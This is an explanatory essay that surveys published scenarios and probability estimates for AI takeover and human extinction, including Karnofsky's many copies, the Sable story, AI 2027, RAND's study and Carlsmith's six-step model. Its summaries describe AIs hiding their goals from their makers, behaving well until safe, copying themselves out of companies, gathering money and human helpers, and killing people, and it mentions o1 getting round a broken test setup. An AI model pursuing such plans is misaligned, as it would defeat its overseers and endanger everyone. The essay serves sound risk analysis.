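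The precautions that matter most also depend on how people would fail to understand the attack. If it relied on unknown science, the AI would probably need experiments, so control over laboratories would help. To detect an attack that would otherwise go unnoticed, people would need records or instruments that the AI can't alter, such as paper logs or a standalone gauge. They would also have to act on an alarm they couldn't explain, which is hard when the system earns billions, especially after a few false alarms from faulty gauges.

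Surprise moves are the only case where more imagination might be enough. Defenders could use their own AIs to look for attacks in advance, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. They fixed every version of the trick they knew about, but the next attacker found another.

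## From 2022: attempts to say how an AI could kill everyone

Many people who hear that AI might kill everyone ask how. Sceptics can't check the answer "by a method nobody can guess", and governments can't guard against it, though it may be right. From 2022, several writers tried to be more specific. They disagree about what would kill people, but in most of their scenarios the AI must first get much the same things.

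### Machines built from molecules

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AI as broadly capable as a person, Yudkowsky claimed that a clever enough AI with an ordinary connection to the world could soon stop depending on anything people had built. His example was nanotechnology, in the form of molecular machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at about the same moment.

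He called this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and might think of something better. That is a sensible way to argue, since one workable plan is enough to show the danger, but it depends on this plan being feasible.

Yudkowsky had called his machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials, reported finding no use of the phrase before one of Yudkowsky's own tweets in 2021. There had been real research on related ideas, though. In the early 2000s, followers of Eric Drexler started a project to build objects from diamond-like material, molecule by molecule. They planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have working factories on the market by 2030.

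They never got through the first stage, which involved placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Atoms stick to whatever holds them, so titotal compares the job to laying bricks with a brick glued to your hand. In one simulation the better of two tool designs failed four times out of five, although a later paper reported that it worked every time. Only one team tried real experiments. Its leader, Philip Moriarty, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few poor images of the surface, and that the team then switched to silicon. The project seems to have petered out in the early 2010s. Titotal guessed that, at that rate of research, such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

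A superintelligence wouldn't work at that rate. One commenter asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and gave them about a 50% chance of inventing some very powerful self-copying technology, but only 5% for a diamond-like one. titotal agreed that something more impressive than bacteria is almost certainly possible in principle, but doubted that even a million superintelligences could build it in a year with the resources on Earth. A program learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but laboratory experiments are much slower because they involve ordering parts, preparing samples and working out what went wrong last time.

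Suppose half of those 60 years would be spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people would finish the thinking almost at once but still wait 30 years for the experiments. To finish in three years, it would also have to run the experiments ten times as fast, which would take laboratories, staff and a good deal of luck to go unnoticed. Vinge's prisoner had the same problem, because it had centuries to think but got very little news from outside.

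Both sides said they were guessing how many experiments the job would take. Yudkowsky has one good precedent, the AI system AlphaFold 2. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins, and fewer of them asked after AlphaFold 2 did it. But AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it also supports titotal's side.

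The criticism weakens the example more than the general claim. If nanotechnology isn't an easy shortcut, the dispute is again about how capable the AI would be. An AI that wanted to get rid of people could choose a method easier than nanotechnology, and one that had already taken control could spend 60 years developing it.

### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagined AIs that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more, and that would be dangerous because there would be so many of them.

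Training an AI takes far more computing than running it does. So whoever trains the first human-level AI will own enough computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

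The same computing could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

He expected the AIs to avoid being switched off by behaving well while they were vulnerable, then finding somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property rented by human allies or on company servers that appeared to be doing their normal work. If people kept human-level AI scarce, a single escaped copy would have many computers to use and few other AIs competing for them.

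Karnofsky set aside why AIs would attack and asked only whether they would win if they all cooperated against humanity. The weak point is the assumption that they would all cooperate. Three hundred million copies would not fight as one force if they disagreed with each other or if half of them stayed loyal to people. Copies of one model might cooperate easily, since they would presumably have much the same goals, but they would also share the same blind spots. By "defeat" Karnofsky meant that AIs could kill, enslave or contain everybody, so his argument was about takeover, not specifically extinction.

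### The same sum in 2026

Real training runs are much smaller than the one Karnofsky imagined. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan disclosed in it that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

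We also need a running cost. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guessed that some of these models use about 450 billion of their internal numbers, or parameters, at each step. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. At 100 tokens a second, that comes to 2 × 450 billion × 100 = 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which happens to be very close to Karnofsky's figure. Keeping his 10<sup>14</sup>:

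$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{14}} = 10^{12}\ \text{seconds} \approx 31{,}700\ \text{years}$$

So the computing for one such run would keep about 32,000 copies going for a year, a ten-thousandth as many as in 2022. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as roughly 150,000 full-time employees who each work 1,800 hours a year, which is about the workforce of a large company.

This is not very reassuring, because the calculation measures how much computing power a training run frees up. Cheaper training therefore lowers the result without reducing the number of computers. If a new method let a company train the same model for a tenth of the cost, the calculation would give a tenth as many copies, but the company could still run as many as before, and its poorer competitors could now train one too.

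The total stock of computers matters more. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. It could run three million copies at once, however much computing the training took. The calculation also leaves out computers that AIs might rent or steal, and it assumes a copy equals a human worker at everything, when a copy may be much faster at some jobs and hopeless at others.

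The 10<sup>26</sup> figure includes the later stages of training but covers only most of the released models, and Nesov pointed out that the strongest ones may well have used more. backslashN, who started the thread, thought the news was bad for any treaty that relies on monitoring large computer clusters, because dangerous models might not need clusters that large.

### RAND counts the survivors

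Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, doubted that AI could cause human extinction and proposed a project to find out. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They studied only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

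They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working through three threats that people already worry about.

| Threat | Could an AI use it to kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely leave survivors |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
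| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger heat-trapping gases | Possibly | The AI would have to organise production on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitors |

(The last two rows are one threat in the study, but the answers are so different that it makes sense to separate them.)

Humanity could survive a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. If something killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people, about 820,000 would be left, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

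| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

To leave only 4,000 people, an attack would have to kill all but one person in every two million. Making a disease deadlier doesn't help beyond a certain point, because it can't kill people who never catch it. If one person in a thousand never caught it, 8.2 million people would survive even a disease that killed everyone it infected.

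The table makes survival look a bit easier than it would be. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, with no power, no hospitals and few farmers. Some of them would die in the following years. But survivors wouldn't be spread evenly. Whole islands or remote villages might survive, and their people would have a much better chance than 100 strangers in a city where everyone else had died.

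Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to finish the job:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to act again after society collapsed

They thought it plausible that someone might build such an AI, perhaps by accident. The team was sceptical and had looked for a reason to dismiss the danger, but it couldn't rule out two routes, each of which it expected to be immensely difficult. Vermeer still opposed stopping AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain. He preferred to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the worst gases and watch more closely for pandemics, all of which would be worth doing even without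 AI.

The study covers only methods people already know about, whereas Tegmark's conqueror is supposed to use one they would not understand. But the result means the conqueror may not need unknown science.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that killing a population is easy once you control it, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry. The survivors in the table would then have time to rebuild only if the AI let them.

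This is a good point, but RAND had partly allowed for it by requiring an AI that can act again after a collapse. The main disagreement is about which part is hard. RAND studied the killing, while the Observatory thinks the hard part is taking control, and that the killing would follow easily if that were the AI's goal. If so, we learn little about the risk by counting warheads, and we should ask how an AI would get control of a world that still has armies and people who can switch it off.

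### Two stories in which everyone dies

*AI 2027* describes one way this could happen. In its ending with the committee, the company stops using an AI that it suspects of working against it. In the other ending, the company keeps using that AI for fear of losing the race with China, and the AI designs a successor that is loyal to the AI rather than to the company. The successor is so useful and persuasive that the government uses it almost everywhere, including in the military. China's AI is no more loyal to its makers, and the two AIs reach a deal at the expense of both countries. Robots build factories that build more robots, and for a few years most people are rich and fairly content. In 2030 the AI decides that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the rest.

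By then the AI has everything on RAND's list. It runs the factories and the armies, people trust it, and the robots can operate without humans. Drones kill the people in the isolated communities that RAND considered the main obstacle. The story covers the killing in only a few sentences because nothing is left to stop it, and different weapons would barely change the plot.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have their AI attack much earlier. The middle part of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about an AI called Sable. During a short but enormous run on difficult mathematics problems, Sable works out that it wants things its makers don't, and hides this from them. It gets copies of itself out of the company, makes money and recruits people, some of whom don't know who they are working for. Then it causes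 a pandemic that is meant to leave survivors, because it still needs people. The survivors hand more and more work to AI to cope, which gives Sable the time and the computers to become much more intelligent. Eventually it has no use for people, and they die as it takes the planet apart for its own purposes.

In this story Sable uses the pandemic to gain control, whereas in *AI 2027* the pandemic comes after the AI has control. Sable's plan also avoids the mistake of Čapek's robots, who killed the people who knew how to make more robots.

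Reviewers found Sable hard to believe. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027* and takes the danger seriously, complained that the plot depends on a new technique that suddenly makes the AI far more capable, and that this made it sound like needlessly dramatic science fiction. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made the more serious objection. The book insists that humanity gets only one try, which makes most sense if AI suddenly leaps from harmless to unbeatable, and she thought the book did little to show that it would.

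Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that the story's details are invented and that they are confident only about how it ends. This answers Alexander's complaint better than Collier's. A writer can replace one invented technique with another, but if AI improves gradually, people would probably catch several clumsier AIs like Sable first. The same objection applies to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The evaluation organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.) Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of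 the timeline in *AI 2027*. A doubling is alarming if it continues, but it is much slower than Sable's progress in its one big night. It also isn't evidence for the last page of *AI 2027*. Forecasters who are right about the pace of research haven't shown that they know what an AI would do with a robot army, though they may deserve more trust in general.

### Deaths that nobody intended

In both stories, the AI intends to get rid of people or at least knows that it will. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) begins with a case in which nobody intends this. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote the paper to answer the question "But how?" They define *omnicide* as the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort cases by who intended to kill, and a case that fits several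 categories goes in the first one it fits.

| Who intended to kill? | Their example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and politics, farmland goes to other uses, and people starve |
| States | Automated defences answer each other's attacks until the war is worldwide |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company uses a biological weapon |
| Individuals | A few people who want humanity dead plan an attack with AI's help |
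| An AI | Two AIs seize power, win a war with human allies, and later use the survivors as raw material |

The categories cover every possible case only because any killing is either intended by somebody or not. The list is therefore a useful reminder of what to guard against, but it doesn't show which row is most likely.

In the first example, robots become good company as well as good workers. People argue about whether robots are slaves, and more and more places give robots legal rights. Robots take the remaining jobs and soon make up most of the customers and voters. Covering a field with solar panels now pays better than growing wheat on it. People protest, but they have no money and not enough votes, and a few years after the world gives up farming, most of them have starved. Some people try violence, and the machines kill them as pests.

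Every step in this example is legal, and many people welcome most of them. The example is a problem for RAND's list because the first requirement is that the AI aims to cause extinction, and nobody here has that aim. Vermeer wrote that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is true of scenarios that start with an AI looking for a weapon. The other three requirements fit the example quite well, since machines control the physical economy, people go along with it for long enough, and the machines can manage without people.

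The two studies also set different standards, so a person could consistently agree with both. Critch and Tsimerman would count a catastrophe with 820,000 survivors as omnicide, because their definition requires only that almost everyone die, but RAND would not count it as extinction.

It's hard to say how likely the starvation story is. It requires people almost everywhere to give up political power peacefully, and not to keep some farmland back when food gets short. Real governments subsidise farming heavily even when it's unprofitable. But the story is less far-fetched if AIs are advising those governments and most tax revenue comes from machines. One expert, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, treats a sudden takeover like those in the two 2025 stories and a gradual loss of power as alternative routes to the same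 end. Precautions against one may not work against the other, since an alarm that detects a rogue AI copying itself to another computer won't go off when a parliament gives robots the vote.

### How detail helps and how it misleads

People can check a specific story in a way they can't check "it would find a way". titotal could compare Yudkowsky's nanotechnology with the laboratory record only because Yudkowsky had named a technology. RAND's work on isolated communities shows where some protection already exists. Most of these accounts also share several steps, in which the AI gets money, computers, human helpers and some way to manage without people. Somebody could look for signs of any of these without knowing which weapon the AI would eventually use.

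But each detail added to a story often makes it feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely to be true. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although both events happening can't be more likely than the break in relations alone.

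Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones did. The whole plan works 35% of the time, which may surprise a reader who found every step convincing. A sceptic can easily misuse this sum, though, because an AI isn't committed to one story. If it had 20 independent plans that each had a 5% chance, at least one of them would work 64% of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

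The plans wouldn't be independent. If all 20 required the AI to escape without anybody noticing, and it had a 30% chance of doing that, the probability that at least one plan would work couldn't be higher than 30%. So refuting one plan should reduce our worry only a little, while blocking a step they all share would reduce it a lot.

One would also expect the public versions to be unconvincing, because publishing a reliable way to kill everyone would be irresponsible. What gets published is therefore vague, too difficult to attempt, or fiction, and a reader who finds it all unimpressive has learned less than it seems. But people who haven't worked out a method can use the same excuse, and an outsider can't distinguish them from people who have.

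## From 2023: whether anyone would survive a takeover, and the odds people give

In most of the stories so far, an AI that gains control goes on to kill everyone. It might not. The chance of the conqueror scenario is the chance that AI takes over multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if it does. People often give one number for the risk from AI without saying which of these they mean. Here are four imaginary people:

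| | Chance of an AI takeover | Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Ben | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Carla | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| David | 76% | 25% | 19% |

Anna, Ben and Carla think a takeover is equally likely, but Anna's final figure is 19 times Carla's. David's final figure is the same as Anna's, although he thinks a takeover is nearly four times as likely as she does. The middle column hardly matters to anyone who thinks permanent disempowerment is about as bad as extinction.

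### Atoms, horses and cows

The middle column depends partly on what an AI would do with people it neither liked nor hated. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that such an AI would destroy them. He began with Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

Living things also contain energy. Soares recalled, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. More importantly, an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would freeze the Earth, even if it had no interest in the atoms in people's bodies. Soares also cited Bostrom's point that people might build a rival AI.

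Sceptics point out that people don't kill all the cows. Soares replied that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are there mostly because some people like them. An AI that liked people would keep them too, but Soares thinks getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

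### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Soares's own figure for the biosphere supports Christiano. It puts the energy in all life on Earth at about ten days of the planet's sunlight, which an AI could use only once. An AI with collectors around the whole Sun would receive that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

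Christiano thought the main drawback of sparing people, for an AI, would be delay. Very fast industrial growth would ruin the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by something like a month. He argued that because the delay would be so short, even a very weak wish to keep people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

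He wasn't all that reassuring. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and he considered three causes more likely than simple indifference:

- AIs might fight each other. A delay of two days costs a united AI civilisation almost nothing, but it could decide which side wins a war.
- A fairly weak AI might kill people to win, or because it had no other way to make sure they weren't a threat.
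- An AI might want something in particular that is bad for people, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. It might also be impatient, or just not like them.

Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* people. But it might then replace them with a version it preferred, which Soares counts as killing everyone. In the same way, people who cared about nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

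### Less than a billionth of the sunlight

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), attacked a cruder version of the argument, which is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with the Earth. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

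$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.37 \times 10^6)^2}{4 \times (1.50 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Here *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, both in metres. The share is less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault would refuse even though he could easily afford it.

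Yudkowsky also didn't think people could pay for their sunlight if an AI could make better use of it. Horses were sent to the glue factory despite comparative advantage, the principle Salib and Goldstein relied on.

Yudkowsky is right that the small amount of resources needed to spare people is not itself a reason to spare them. But Christiano claimed only that a weak reason would be enough, and Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked. So the two mostly disagree about whether a misaligned AI would want, even slightly, for living people to survive.

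Even a weak wish to save people might not be enough. Suppose an AI must give up a billionth of everything it could ever reach to save the Earth, and that this share is one galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If the AI always wants the next star as much as the last, it will save people only if it values them more than a hundred billion stars. The small share helps people much more if the AI values each extra star less than the one before, as a billionaire presumably gets less out of the last $77 than the first.

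An easygoing AI might not want all the sunlight, but Yudkowsky answered that companies wouldn't stop at building one. He said that if an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. Companies also train AI to keep trying, because persistent systems solve harder problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start, and it found a way to start the program and make it output the answer. That is good evidence that a model will persist at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that the model would want unlimited resources once the task was over.

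### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

By extinction he meant that every human would be dead within 300 years because of the takeover. His idea of death includes changing people without their consent so drastically that they are effectively somebody else. He considered three causes:

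| Cause | How many would die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth ruins the Earth | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The AI actively wants people dead or drastically changed | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, which he rounded to 25%. He expected about 35% of people to die even if humanity avoided extinction, so the expected share of people who die is 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%.

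The first row matters most. Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for their survival. If it had such a reason, he saw roughly a 15% chance that the reason wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never act on something so unimportant to it. This leaves an 85% × 85%, or 72%, chance that people would survive the AI's growth. He raised that to about 75% because some AIs might not want to grow fast at all.

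A commenter who liked the reasoning gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would have even a slight reason to spare people. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5% gives about an 11% chance of surviving the growth, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one guess about the motives of an AI that doesn't exist. Survivors might also be left with little, since an AI barely motivated to spare them could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

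Greenblatt didn't think any of this should change what people do, since a takeover would be terrible either way, and Christiano had said much the same. Someone in the discussion of Soares's post objected that most people care a lot about whether they and their families will be killed, and compared claims of near-certain death to a climate activist's false claim that one missed target would soon kill everybody. The objection is fair, because Greenblatt's 25%, though frightening, is well below the near-certainty in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

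### Losing control without an attack

Greenblatt's definition of takeover leaves out power that AIs gain by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the deal. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described roughly this kind of future in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose their practical reasons to look after people, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

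The losses can reinforce each other. A company that earns its money with AI can spend some of that money lobbying for laws that favor AI-run companies, and a government that taxes those companies has less need to listen to voters. Nobody has to plan this, and competition makes it hard to refuse, as Aguirre argued it does with delegation.

Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of how people might fare. Their governments depend less on citizens' work, and many have treated their citizens badly. Norway's has not, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. So the outcome may depend on which institutions people have before their government stops relying on them for money. Even in the worst oil states, the rulers are human and need food and clean air. Rulers who needed neither could let people starve, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland.

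### Carlsmith's six steps

The other column in the opening table gives the chance that a takeover happens at all. The best-known attempt to calculate it is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He split the danger into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

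| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
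| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without anyone dying. The figure for takeover is therefore the 5.4% in the fifth row. Multiplying it by Greenblatt's one in four would give about a 1.4% chance of takeover and extinction.

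Carlsmith's reasons are more useful than his percentages. He gave the third step only 40% because ordinary testing should reveal many problems and companies lose money when their products misbehave. He expected smaller accidents to warn people before the fourth step. The fifth step is a very big jump from the fourth, since $1 trillion in damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused. But he thought a world that had let that much damage happen would be in serious trouble.

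In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Before then, his central estimate had moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The mathematics of 2026 makes 65% look too low for the first step. If the first two steps were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to 9.9%. But those probabilities might change too. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and people will have much less time if the first step comes early.

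### Why multiplying can mislead

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at 2%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, wrote after Trump had passed four of them. He said that this way of reasoning can make almost anything look unlikely, for three reasons:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has surprised everyone four times is probably stronger than they thought.
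- The outcome may have other routes that skip some stages.
- People avoid extreme percentages, so adding more stages pushes the total down.

The first problem can be large. Suppose three things must go wrong, and you think alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it's easy, so each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those chances gives 12.5%. But one thing going wrong is a sign that the others will too, so the right answer is the average of 0.9<sup>3</sup> and 0.1<sup>3</sup>, which is 36.5%.

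Critics replied that conditional steps are a good way to reason if done carefully, and one reported that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project used them all the time. Carlsmith had already named all three problems. He pointed out that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen, and he rewrote the argument with three steps, which again came to 5%. The match isn't an independent check, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

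The method can also exaggerate danger. Someone could list ten things that must go right for people to stay in control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the chance of staying in control is only 11%.

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, went through the version with three steps.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
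| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | About 5% | About 77% |

Soares and Carlsmith differ least about how soon the technology will arrive. Soares's figure for the last step is nearly five times Carlsmith's, largely because Soares thinks a clever enough AI could work out how to build something like Yudkowsky's nanomachines mostly by thinking.

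The forecasting company Good Judgment also had *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, review Carlsmith's argument. In May 2023 they rated his first three steps more likely than he did, at 80%, 90% and 58%. But they gave only a 25% chance to the trillion dollars of damage and 5% to that damage growing into full disempowerment. So they expected unsafe AI, but also expected people to deal with it. Multiplying their six figures gives about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the whole thing was 1%, five times as high, so their answer depended heavily on how the question was asked.

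### What AI researchers told the surveys

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

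*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some people gave very high numbers. The question combines extinction and disempowerment, so Anna and Ben from the opening table would both answer 20%, and the answers don't show how many researchers expect people to survive.

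The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. They gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for machines being able to take over every *occupation*, the even-odds date was 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

Nobody can check the researchers' extinction odds, but some of their other forecasts can now be checked. They gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came after three. Since they badly underestimated the speed of progress, they may have underestimated the danger too, because people will have less time to prepare. However, the mistake is little evidence of what an AI would do with power.

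Superforecasters have better records, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters and specialists argued about such risks for months, but their views hardly converged. The median superforecaster ended with a forecast of about 2% that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median AI expert with 12%. For extinction, the figures were about 0.4% and 3%. Those forecasts are now four years old and predate ChatGPT.

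### The numbers of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years, but added that the company was trying its best (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, 2026). Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

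Other people's numbers are hard to compare because they refer to different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several, and Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the exact words behind Amodei's and Bengio's figures.

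| Who | Chance | Of what? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated |
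| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer (2023) | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom", which can mean several things | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |

Hubinger's figure is one of the lower ones in the table, but his claim is one of the stronger ones because it is about everyone dying within ten years. If he agreed with Greenblatt that a takeover has a one in four chance of killing everyone, he would have to think a takeover in that time at least 40% likely. If he put that chance at nine in ten, 11% would be enough.

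Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". People at AI companies have seen systems that outsiders haven't, so their guesses may reflect some private information. But they also chose to work on a technology they thought would be extremely powerful, and people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety and to make headlines.

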